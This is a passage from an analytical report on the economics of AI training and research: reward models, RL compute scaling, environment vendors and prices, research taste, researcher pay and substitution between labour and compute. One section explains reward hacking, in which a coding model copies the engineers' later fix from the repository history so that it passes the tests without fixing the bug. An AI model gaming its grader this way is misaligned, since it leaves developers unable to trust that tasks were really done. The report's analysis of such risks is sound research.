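Labs used RL with human preferences before they used it on maths and code. People compare pairs of answers, and the lab trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The usual formula puts the probability that people prefer answer i to answer j at 1/(1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)), where rᵢ and rⱼ are the reward model's scores for the two answers. A one-point lead gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. The reward model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

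Training on maths and code often needs no reward model, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one or run a set of tests. A slide deck has no single right answer. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* describes how companies that sell training data hire management consultants and designers to grade sample decks or write a rubric, which lists what a good deck should contain. A language model can then mark each attempt against the rubric.

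| Source of the score | What people supply | Typical use | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | Comparisons between pairs of answers | Summaries, general assistance | The reward model favours features, such as length, that only sometimes make an answer better |
| Automatic checks | Problems with known answers, or tests for a program | Maths, code | An attempt passes without doing the task |
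| Rubrics marked by a model | Criteria and sample grades | Slides, reports, legal and financial work | The rubric leaves something out, or the marking model misjudges an attempt |

In each case, people supply their judgement once, and software applies it, including any mistakes, to far more attempts than they could mark themselves.

### Why more training makes a flawed score worse

An imperfect score is most useful early in training, because among a model's ordinary answers, those with higher scores are usually better. As training pushes towards the highest scores, it produces more answers that score well only because the scorer is wrong about them. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

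Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human comparisons would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimised answers against them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but the large model's score, which they treated as the truth, rose and then fell.

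The simplest way to optimise is to generate n answers and keep the one with the highest score. For this method, the gain in the true score follows

R = d × (α − β × d)

Here d, which grows slowly with n, is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones. The constant α reflects the benefit of optimising, and β the harm from the scorer's errors. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). The formula for RL replaces the d inside the brackets with log d and also has a peak.

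With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, keeping the best of 147 answers brings d to 2 and the true gain to its peak of 1. Keeping the best of 22,000 uses 150 times the compute but brings d to 3 and lowers the gain to 0.75. A better reward model with half the β would raise the gain from the same 22,000 answers to about 1.9.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the reward models did little better than guessing. Gao and colleagues calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, splitting RL training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add β × d × log k to the true score. Feedback is therefore more useful on the model's latest answers than on old ones.

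In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive an upper limit on the gain, proportional to the square root of the smaller of log M and K. M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the lab allows. To test the dependence on M, they had a 70-billion-parameter model label up to 300,000 pairs of answers and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on the labels. A curve proportional to the square root of log M fitted the results well. For the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but curves proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse.

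If the gain is proportional to √(log M), doubling the comparisons from 300,000 to 600,000 raises it by only 2.7%. Doubling the gain would take about 8 × 10²¹ comparisons (300,000⁴), so paying people to label more of the same kind of data would soon become a poor investment. The result is limited because a model supplied the labels, and Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model by RL. All the comparisons also used the original model's answers, so the study did not test the fresh feedback that Gao and colleagues' calculation supports.

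Automatic checks can be wrong too. A typical coding task asks the model to fix a bug in an old version of a real program. If the files it receives still include the project's later history, the model can find the engineers' own fix and copy it. Barber and Denain point to a case of this on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bugs. The copied fix passes the tests, so the grader gives full marks, and training on that reward would make the model more likely to search the history and less likely to find the bug. Earning a reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking.

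Removing the later history closes this loophole, but others are hard to foresee. The people Barber and Denain interviewed consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder of an environment company said they needed "many many iterations" to check for it.

### What raises the ceiling of RL training

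Even with a reliable grader, adding compute to an RL run eventually stops helping. For *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure where this happens, which would cost about $1 million at the example lab's rental price. Most of their runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 53,000 maths problems, with a program checking the answers. Every 100 training steps, they measured the pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each.

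The pass rate followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run, which took 100,000. The fitted curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. A power law like those for pre-training, fitted to the same data, predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem.

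| Run | GPU-hours to half the gain | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, standard settings | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Same model, longer attempts | 11,272 | 64.5% |
| Same model, larger batches | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run gave ceilings within about 2 percentage points of each other, so the differences in the table are probably real. Longer attempts and larger batches raised the ceiling but slowed early progress. The larger model had a higher ceiling and made faster early progress, overtaking the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute.

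Some changes to the method raised the ceiling without a larger model or longer attempts. The GPUs that generate attempts and those that update the model run different software, which gives slightly different probabilities for the same token. Computing the last layer at higher precision reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Replacing the loss function, the formula that turns rewards into parameter changes, also raised the ceiling by a large margin. It also helped to leave out problems whose attempts all earned the same reward and to retire those the model already solved at least 90% of the time.

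Other choices mostly affected speed. The method of scaling rewards within a batch made little difference to the final pass rate. Sending attempts to the training GPUs in a continuous stream left fewer GPUs idle, so the model reached its ceiling much sooner.

Whether a choice changes the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then undid them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours each. Every version reached about the same ceiling, within the 2-point margin, and differed mainly in speed. Even the extra numerical precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model once the other choices were in place, though it still helped Scout. Their explanation is that some of these choices protect against the same problems, so a change that greatly improves a weak recipe may add little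 to a strong one.

Stability also limits how much compute a recipe can use. A version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours as more attempts hit the length limit. Khatri and colleagues found that training usually broke down once 10–15% of attempts hit that limit, which gives engineers an early warning. Runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on held-back problems was still rising.

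An invented example shows how much the ceiling can matter. Two recipes start at a pass rate of 30% and have B = 2. The quick recipe has a ceiling of 60% and makes half its gain by 2,500 GPU-hours. The slow recipe has a ceiling of 70% but needs 5,000 GPU-hours to make half its gain.

| GPU-hours | Cost at $2.50 an hour | Quick recipe | Slow recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | $6,250 | 45% | 38% |
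| 10,000 | $25,000 | 58% | 62% |
| 100,000 | $250,000 | 60% | 70% |

The slow recipe does better with 10,000 GPU-hours than the quick one does with 100,000. A lab that compared them only at 2,500 GPU-hours would choose the wrong one, because the curves do not cross until about 7,100. Fitting a curve to each run reduces this risk, but the runs must be long enough to show where they are levelling off.

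### Who builds the tasks and what they cost

Specialised start-ups now build RL environments for labs. Companies such as Mercor, Surge, Handshake and Turing, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, now sell environments too. Labs also build their own, partly to avoid paying a vendor's margin and partly to keep their training priorities secret.

*AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, radio station WOWO's summary of a report in *The Atlantic*, describes environments that simulate workplaces, with financial records, internal emails and office gossip. The company Turing invented one of them, a pillow manufacturer called Cirrus Sleep. Former lawyers and investment bankers help write the scenarios, and one legal case includes more than 100 fictional documents. For coding tasks, ChinaTalk reports that vendors buy companies' code repositories, which already contain the bugs and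 the engineers' fixes.

Barber and Denain collected the following prices from their interviews and from published reports.

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Typical contract | Often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive use | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

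At $1,000 each, 5,000 tasks would cost the example lab $5 million, as much as five researchers or 228 GPUs for a year.

Industry spending on RL environments and other training data is growing quickly but is much smaller than spending on compute. *The Information* reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. OpenAI, a larger company, was expected to spend about $19 billion on R&D compute in 2026. Weinberg and Hornstein report in *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that make AI models. That revenue covers more than RL environments, so it isn't an estimate of labs' spending on them. ChinaTalk puts American vendors' data sales to Chinese labs at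 roughly half a billion dollars.

Money alone does not produce good tasks quickly. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work was hard. A researcher at a newer lab worried that contractors would have a language model write the tasks. Another complained that many copied websites were too buggy to be useful.

### Whether cheap tasks waste compute

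Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should pay much more for each task. They wrote for Mechanize, a company that builds RL tasks for sale, so their conclusion suits their business. Their argument starts from the compute spent on one task. They expected an attempt to take 500,000 tokens within a year, and they priced those tokens at $15 per million, which is what customers then paid for output from xAI's Grok 4. With 64 attempts, one training run costs

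500,000 × 64 × $15/1,000,000 = $480 per task

If the lab uses the task in five runs, the total is $2,400. They argue that spending only $100 to build the task would be like putting cheap tires on a Ferrari. In August 2025, they predicted that labs would soon pay a few thousand dollars per task. Barber and Denain report a range of $200 to $2,000, which is mostly below that prediction but well above $100.

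The $2,400 figure may be too high because it is based on the price a lab charges customers, which is more than the lab's own cost of running the model. If the markup were threefold, the figure would fall to $800. Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because the lab could have sold the same compute, but that reasoning holds only if the lab has customers waiting to buy it. jsd, a commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, estimates that the compute for one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each.

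How much a lab should pay for quality depends on this estimate. Suppose 20% of cheap tasks have faulty graders and the compute spent on those tasks is wasted. Fixing every grader would save $480 per task if each task uses $2,400 of compute, $200 if it uses $1,000, and $2 if it uses $10. The true saving may be larger, because faulty graders can also reinforce bad behavior in the model.

The argument is convincing about checking tasks but less convincing about how much to spend on tasks overall. Erdil and colleagues predict that spending on data and compute will grow in proportion because a model needs both. But two inputs can both be essential and still warrant very different shares of the budget. How much a lab should pay for one more task depends partly on whether it could get as much from reusing the tasks it already has.

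### Whether expertise matters more than compute beyond some point

Vendors make a stronger claim. In *RL environments for agentic AI*, a guide published by the data company Prolific, Fehler (2026) claims that the environments used to train and test AI agents, rather than scale, now limit their progress. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* reports a similar view from Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months and is building datasets to sell. He expects labs to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data collection in the coming years. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a forum post sceptical of such hopes, describes a milder claim that RL has so far relied on poor environments and that good ones would bring a large improvement.

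Khatri and colleagues' curves give this view some support, because they show diminishing returns to GPUs when the model and the set of problems are fixed. With B = 2, a run that has used four times C_mid has made 94% of its possible gain, and doubling its compute would add only another 4 percentage points of that gain.

But this limit varies from run to run. A larger model, longer attempts and larger batches all raised it, and all of them require more compute. Khatri and colleagues kept the problems and the grader fixed, so their study cannot show how much improving either would have helped. More feedback can also bring diminishing returns. If Aouad and colleagues are right, adding more preference labels of the same kind brings very small gains once a lab has a few hundred thousand. Better feedback may still be valuable, but having more people give feedback doesn't necessarily make it better.

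It is hard to tell why a run has leveled off from the plateau alone. In Khatri and colleagues' early tests, much of the trouble behind the 52% ceiling came from rounding errors, but it could easily have been mistaken for a shortage of good problems. A lab that hired subject experts to write new problems would have paid for the wrong remedy, because raising the ceiling took researchers' skill.

Automatic checks also weaken the claim. One pass through Khatri and colleagues' training problems, at 16 attempts each, produces about 830,000 attempts and takes roughly 1,500 GPU-hours, or $3,750 at the example lab's price. Paying people $50 an hour to mark the attempts, at two minutes each, would cost $1.4 million. A program can mark them for almost nothing. People still have to write the problems, but each problem can be reused for many attempts and several models.

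Language models can take over some of the remaining work. They can mark answers against a rubric, write variations on existing tasks and give partial credit for completing stages of a long task. This lowers the cost per task, but if the model makes an error about the subject when writing a task, the task's grader may reward the same error. Human experts are then most useful for checking a sample, especially the attempts with the highest rewards, where reward hacking is most likely.

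Generating the attempts also takes a lot of compute. In their 80-GPU runs, Khatri and colleagues used 64 GPUs solely for this. Chetan Rane, a product head at the data vendor Scale AI, says RL needs much more compute than earlier methods (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). Rane sells environments, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the need for chips. A lab that buys twice as many tasks and trains on each as thoroughly as before will need about twice the compute to generate attempts.

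Environments could be the bottleneck even if 1% more of them brought much less progress than 1% more compute, because labs appear to spend far less on them. Spending figures alone can't establish whether they are. Suppose a lab spends $1 on environments for every $19 on R&D compute, the ratio of Anthropic's reported plan to OpenAI's projected budget. An extra dollar would then bring more progress if spent on environments than on compute, provided that 1% more environments brought more than a nineteenth of the progress that 1% more compute would. This assumes that the extra environments are as good as the existing ones, and the interviews suggest that labs struggle to maintain that quality.

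A lab can test whether more compute or better tasks would improve a model more by training two copies of it, spending the same amount on extra GPU time for one and better tasks for the other. Experts should then grade both copies on tasks that neither was trained on, without knowing which copy produced the work. If the lab compared rewards instead, a copy that had learned to exploit the training grader could score higher.

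### Work that is hard to grade

The case for expertise is strongest where no program can check the result. Ho argues that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". Watching an expert do a job well shows one good way to do it, but not whether a different way would also have worked. A grader that accepts only the expert's approach would penalize good alternatives, while a looser one might reward bad work.

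The same difficulty appears in code, though code is easier to check than most work. Some programs are much easier to maintain than others that pass the same tests. Where good examples are easier to get than a reliable grader, labs can train a model to imitate the examples instead of using RL. Imitation avoids a faulty reward, but it does little to help the model recognise its own mistakes or find better methods than those in the examples.

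How much expert feedback labs will need depends largely on whether skills learned in domains with checkable answers carry over to others. If practice on maths and code also makes a model better at legal research, a lab can spend most of its money on compute and cheap automatic checks. If it doesn't, the lab needs separate tasks and experts for each profession. Rane told Kantrowitz that some transfer happens but has "fundamental limitations". Ho says GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, succeeds on only about 30% of complex bioinformatics analyses, a field in which he plans to sell data. Adam Hunt, a Cambridge researcher, argues that models keep improving at code and advanced maths while their writing and simple logic stagnate or get worse, but he is only about 40% confident in this view.

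For work of this kind, expert judgement can cost far more than compute. Suppose a specialist charges $150 an hour and takes two hours to assess a research report. Grading 64 attempts would cost $19,200, which is 40 times the $480 that Erdil and colleagues estimate for generating them. A lab could pay the specialist $300 to grade one attempt and have a model grade the other 63 with a rubric, but the model's judgement would then limit the quality of the training. The choice of a research direction is even harder to grade, because it may take months to find out whether it was right.

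## What the judgement of researchers is worth

Researchers usually have more ideas than their lab can test, so someone has to choose which ones to try. Research taste is the ability to choose experiments that turn out to be worth running. Better taste gets more out of the GPUs a lab already has, so its value can be roughly estimated.

### Taste as a multiplier

A simple model treats a lab's progress over a year as a product:

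progress = experiments run × share that succeed × average gain from each success

Compute mostly sets how many experiments a lab can run, while researchers' taste affects how many succeed and how much each success helps. Suppose the example lab uses its whole cluster for 70-billion-parameter tests, which lets it run 430 a year. If one in ten succeeds and each success cuts the compute needed for a given result by 1%, the 43 successes together cut it by 35%.

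If the researchers chose tests well enough that one in five succeeded, the lab would have 86 successes and a cut of 58%. At its old success rate, the lab would need to run 860 tests to get as many successes, which would take another 20,000 GPUs at $438 million a year. Doubling the success rate is therefore worth about $2.2 million a year per researcher, more than twice what the lab pays them. This estimate is based on the price of the extra GPUs, so the better judgement is worth less if the lab would not buy a second cluster at that price.

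A researcher's judgement is worth more when they direct more compute. A researcher with an equal share of the cluster has 100 GPUs, so doubling their success rate is worth $2.2 million a year. For someone who decides what 5,000 GPUs run, the same improvement is worth $110 million a year.

When the cluster is already full, hiring a researcher whose ideas succeed only 5% of the time makes the lab slightly worse off, because testing those ideas displaces better ones. Managers can sometimes gain more by moving GPUs between researchers. If half the staff succeed 15% of the time and the other half 5%, giving the whole cluster to the better half raises the lab's success rate from 10% to 15%. This has the same effect as adding 10,000 GPUs, provided the better half has twice as many ideas of the same quality.

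A high success rate does not prove good taste, because a cautious researcher can get one by testing only safe ideas. A researcher who succeeds half the time with gains of 0.5% adds 0.25% per test on average, half as much as one who succeeds once in 20 tests with gains of 10%. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports an interview with a doctoral student who thought research ideas had a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few matter a great deal. The student added that even experts with decades of experience struggle to tell which are which.

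Researchers' taste also takes a long time to measure. Suppose one researcher succeeds in 10% of tests and another in 20%, and each success brings the same gain. After 20 tests each, the weaker researcher still has a one in four chance of matching or beating the stronger one's number of successes. On 100 GPUs, 20 tests take about nine years with 70-billion-parameter models and about a month with 7-billion-parameter models. But someone who is good at choosing small tests may be less good at guessing what will work in large models.

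### What the product leaves out

The model treats each idea as separate, but ideas overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the improvements they tested, the total gain was smaller than the separate results predicted. The example lab's second 43 successes would probably add less than its first 43, whether they came from better taste or more GPUs. A lab that uses more GPUs to double its tests also has to go further down its list of ideas, and if its researchers ranked the list well, the later ideas will succeed less often. Doubling the success rate may then be worth more than doubling the compute.

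Failed tests add nothing to the product, although they can rule out a whole family of ideas or show what to try next. Researchers who run more tests also get more practice at choosing them, so some of what looks like good judgement at a large lab may come from the GPUs it could afford in earlier years.

The model also assumes that every result is correct. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview from November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever what research taste is. Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence (SSI), described a sense of how AI ought to work, based on simplicity and on the right lessons from the brain. This sense matters most when an experiment contradicts it, because the idea may be wrong or the code may have a bug, and the result alone doesn't show whether to keep debugging. If one idea in ten is good but bugs hide half of the good ones, the lab's measured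 success rate is 5%. Researchers who knew which failures to distrust could double that rate without having better ideas. But trusting that sense can also keep someone working for months on an idea that is wrong.

### Whether ideas are scarcer than GPUs

In the same interview, Sutskever made the larger claim that AI has returned to an "age of research". In his account, researchers tried many things between about 2012 and 2020, then found that adding compute and data to one recipe, pre-training, reliably gave a better model. Companies liked this because it was a much safer investment than telling researchers to discover something. But he says pre-training will run out of text, and compute is already so large that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform everything. He also says the field has more companies than ideas because everyone has been working on the same approach.

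He agrees that compute used to be the limit. In the 1990s, he said, people had good ideas but could only demonstrate them at a scale too small to convince anyone. Since then, the compute needed to prove an idea has become easy to get. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, used two GPUs. The experiments behind the Transformer used 8 to 64 GPUs from 2017, which he estimated were equivalent to roughly two of today's. He also argued that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, was not especially compute-heavy.

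Sutskever acknowledged that research needs some compute, and that having much more helps a company build the best system, especially when every company uses the same approach. He has a reason to play down the advantage of large clusters, since his company, SSI, has raised $3 billion, far less than its main rivals. He argued that the gap in research compute is smaller than the gap in funding, because rivals spend much of their money on serving customers and developing products.

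Patel replied that the Transformer won people over gradually, as they tested it with increasing compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next Transformer. He cited estimates that OpenAI spends $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than SSI has raised in total. Sutskever answered that larger companies must divide their compute among many more projects, and that SSI has enough compute to prove its ideas.

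Like Barnett's figures, the examples of AlexNet and the Transformer leave out the GPUs used to test ideas that failed. Suppose the example lab tries 1,000 ideas at the size of the Transformer's experiments, for about $70 each, or $70,000 in total. Testing the best 50 at 7 billion parameters then costs about $500,000 in total, and testing the best ten at 70 billion parameters costs $10 million in total. Using the winner in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs another $17 million.

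So even if a thousand ideas fail for each one that works, the early failures cost very little. Sutskever is right that a lab can look for ideas cheaply. Nearly all the money goes on testing which promising ideas to trust, and good judgement saves the most at that stage. A team that could confidently cut the ten finalists to five would save $5 million, 70 times the cost of the whole first stage.

Published GPU counts may also be too low. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the survey of 229 first authors mentioned earlier, compared the GPU counts in papers with the counts their authors later gave. Of the 140 papers with both figures, 46% had reported fewer GPUs than their authors later gave, and 15% had reported more. Some of the extra GPUs may have run experiments that the authors left out of the paper. Even so, the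 accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, so a lot of publishable work needs little hardware.

Researchers can also develop poor judgement from small experiments. A Google DeepMind researcher quoted in *How do top AI labs vet architecture algorithm changes* warned that a team that keeps improving efficiency at small scale may drift towards methods that stop working at large scale. He recommended continuing to do big runs as well. Researchers can't learn which small-scale results to believe without seeing the results of large runs.

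### What researchers say limits them

In April 2023, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *The Main Resource is the Human*, a survey that asked AI researchers in the United States about compute, data and talent. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) describes the method more fully. CSET collected email addresses for about 27,000 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences, and for about 3,900 people in technical AI jobs. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, which together amounted to less than 2% of the addresses. Most came in June and July 2022, a few months before ChatGPT was released. Of those who completed the survey, 67% worked in universities and 29% in industry.

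| Question | People | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to the success of your most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
| First spending priority if your project's budget doubled | 52% | about a fifth | about a fifth |

The budget question is about where the next dollar should go, which is close to this report's definition of a bottleneck. Just over half the respondents would have hired researchers or engineers first. Respondents also reported rejecting and abandoning projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Although 43% had not rejected any project for lack of compute in the previous two years, 76% had at least sometimes revised one for that reason. Of the respondents, 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress. Only 40% strongly agreed that it would drive the next decade's, while 53% strongly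 agreed that better algorithms would.

These answers are weak evidence about frontier labs. Gelles and colleagues asked respondents how many GPU-hours their most compute-intensive project had used. The top two brackets were 50,001 to 500,000 and more than 500,000, and so few people fell into them that the researchers had to combine the two. The example lab's cluster supplies 500,000 GPU-hours in 25 hours. That amount is only slightly more than one 70-billion-parameter test takes, and GPT-4.5 probably took at least 170 times as much.

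According to CSET, people in the survey who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it and more often chose it as their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues conclude that a shortage of compute holds back work on large foundation models but affects only a small minority of researchers. Micah Musser (2023), the lead author of the original report, argued that policy should suit the whole field and not just "a few important but anomalous language models", which are the models this report is about.

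Researchers may also have adapted to the compute they had. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Gelles and Kinoshita suggest that academics without many GPUs had already moved to topics that need few. Someone who gave up on training large models years ago would not report rejecting such a project recently. The survey therefore measures what limits the projects people chose and could miss a shortage that determined the choice.

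More recently, Field and colleagues interviewed fewer people but more of the relevant ones. They spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven who worked at frontier companies and four who had done so before. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder for AI to master. Two said that producing ideas is fairly easy and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad, which is the skill the simple product rewards.

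The questions were about whether AI could automate AI research, so the answers are only indirect evidence about what limits labs today. The researchers also chose whether to take part, and 157 of the 182 people invited did not.

### What pay shows

In 2025, Meta started offering a few AI researchers very large pay packages. *The New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, aged 24, had agreed to join for about $250 million over four years. That is $62.5 million a year, which at the example lab's prices would rent about 2,850 GPUs, a seventh of that lab's cluster. Meta's choice to spend this much on one person rather than on chips suggests that it considers talent the scarcer input.

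It is less clear from these offers how much the next hire would be worth. If researchers in general were worth anything like the amounts offered, labs would hire them by the thousand. Oliver Sourbut, an AI safety researcher, points out that labs' workforces have stayed fairly small. High pay for a few people therefore suggests large differences between individuals more than a high return to adding staff. Even that conclusion may be wrong, because the offers have several other possible explanations.

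The amount of compute researchers direct can explain much of their pay. At a lab with OpenAI's projected $19 billion budget for R&D compute, someone who directs 1% of the compute controls $190 million a year and would have to make it a third more productive to justify pay of $62.5 million. For a researcher with 100 GPUs at the example lab, raising a 10% success rate to 100% would be worth only about $20 million more, far less than that pay. The same researcher can earn far more at a large lab because it has more GPUs. On this account, high pay reflects abundant compute and may rise further as clusters grow.

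Companies may also be paying for what a researcher knows about a rival. Someone who leaves a leading lab knows which experiments worked there and which failed, and the failures are harder to learn about from outside. If that knowledge let the example lab skip 60 of its 70-billion-parameter tests, it would save about $60 million, even if the new researcher had no taste. Some of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected secrets to leak this way. But this knowledge goes out of date, so it can justify a large payment on arrival more easily than high pay for many years. It also doesn't explain every hire, since Deitke came from a start-up and, before that, a non-profit institute, and had no frontier lab's secrets to bring.

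Some large offers are closer to buying part of a company. Sutskever told Patel that Meta tried to acquire SSI while SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion. He refused, but his co-founder went to Meta and, as Sutskever put it, gained "a lot of near-term liquidity". An offer to a founder has to make up for losing the chance of a much larger payout later, so the reported sum includes the price of the shares as well as the value of the research.

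In Sourbut's own explanation, an AI company earns high margins on a model only while no rival has one as good, and prices fall quickly once others catch up. Being slightly ahead is therefore worth far more than the difference in quality suggests. Suppose a new model earns $20 million a day in extra profit until a rival matches it. If a researcher makes a year-long project 1% faster, the model comes out almost four days earlier and earns an extra $73 million. A company could sensibly pay that researcher $62.5 million a year for only a 1% speedup.

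This makes pay a poor measure of how much taste speeds up research. The offers show that Meta expected a large commercial return, which could come from a large or tiny improvement in research. The same applies to compute, since a lab racing to release a model first will also pay more for GPUs than their effect on research alone would justify.

### How much better judgement could get

Sourbut uses this argument to suggest that even researchers with much better taste than today's best teams might not speed up progress very much. He thinks taste varies fairly smoothly between researchers, extra researchers working in parallel soon add little, and progress depends heavily on how many experiments a lab can run. Sutskever otherwise puts far more weight on ideas, but he partly agrees. When Patel asked what a lab would gain from many copies of him, Sutskever expected diminishing returns because a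 lab needs people who think differently.

In the simple product, however, taste and the number of experiments count equally. For experiments to matter more, taste must be closer to its limit. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so perfect choices would raise it only fourfold if the best teams already succeed 25% of the time, but fiftyfold if they succeed 2% of the time. Researchers with better taste can also find ideas with larger gains, and the size of those gains has no obvious limit. Sourbut's conclusion therefore depends on numbers that outsiders do not have.

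Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) comes closest to giving an estimate. It reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that AI copies of the staff gave their company 900 times as much thinking but the same compute for experiments. Most said the main limit would be the time experiments take to run. The researchers then estimated how much each of several factors would speed up the experimental part of a project.

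| Researcher | Better-designed experiments | Using smaller models whenever possible | No bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% faster | 5% faster | 30% faster |
| 2 | less than from removing bugs | more than from removing bugs | 1.5 to 2 times as fast |
| 3 | 2 to 4 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| 4 | 2 to 5 times as fast | "massively" faster | 2 to 5 times as fast |
| 5 | 10–15% faster | 15–20% faster | 5% faster |

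Two of the five researchers support Sourbut: they expected almost unlimited thought to make experiments only 10–15% faster through better design. One interviewee said that choosing experiments almost perfectly "isn't that much better than what competent researchers already do", and another point raised was that noisy results limit this skill. But researchers 3 and 4 expected gains equivalent to at least doubling the cluster. Four of the five gave an answer for smaller models that can be compared with their answer for better design, and three of those four ranked smaller models higher. Knowing how small a test can be while still giving the right answer may be more valuable than knowing which idea to test.

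Five people whom Forethought found through its own contacts can't settle how much researchers' judgement is worth, but a lab could measure this for its own researchers. It would use 1% of its compute to test a random sample of the ideas they had rejected. At the example lab, that would pay for about 430 tests at 7 billion parameters and cost $4.4 million a year. If 10% of the ideas the researchers chose succeed and only 2% of the rejected ones do, their judgement makes each test five times as likely to succeed. If the rejected ideas do almost as well, their judgement adds little, and the lab would do better to spend the money on more tests. The comparison would miss ideas that work only in larger models, so the lab should repeat a few of the tests at 70 billion parameters before it changes whom it hires.

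## How far researchers and compute can replace each other

People can partly replace GPUs, because a researcher with good judgement can learn from one small test what a less careful colleague would need ten tests to learn. GPUs can also partly replace people, because a lab with plenty of them can test every variant of an idea instead of paying someone to work out which is best. If people can easily replace GPUs, a lab that cannot get more chips can keep speeding up by hiring, or by running AI models as researchers. If they can't, the extra researchers soon end up waiting for GPUs.

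### The production function

Economists often describe the exchange between two inputs with the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research progress, K is compute and L is labour, each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α is the percentage by which Y would rise today if compute alone rose by 1%, and 1 − α is the corresponding percentage for labour.

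The remaining symbol, ρ, determines how easily one input replaces the other, as measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a lab that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ%. The inputs are complements when ρ is negative (σ below 1) and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes Y = K^α × L^(1−α), the Cobb-Douglas form, which Greenblatt's formula for software progress also has.

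Suppose the weights are equal and ρ is −0.2, which makes σ 0.83. Doubling the labour at fixed compute gives

Y = [0.5 + 0.5 × 2^(−0.2)]^(−5) = 0.935^(−5) = 1.40

With 100 times the labour, the bracket falls to 0.699 and Y is about 6. As labour grows without limit, L^(−0.2) shrinks toward zero, the bracket approaches 0.5, and Y approaches 0.5^(−5), or 32. Without more compute, no number of researchers could make progress more than 32 times as fast.

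| Labour, at fixed compute | Progress, ρ = −0.4 | Progress, ρ = −0.2 | Progress, Cobb-Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.38 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no limit |

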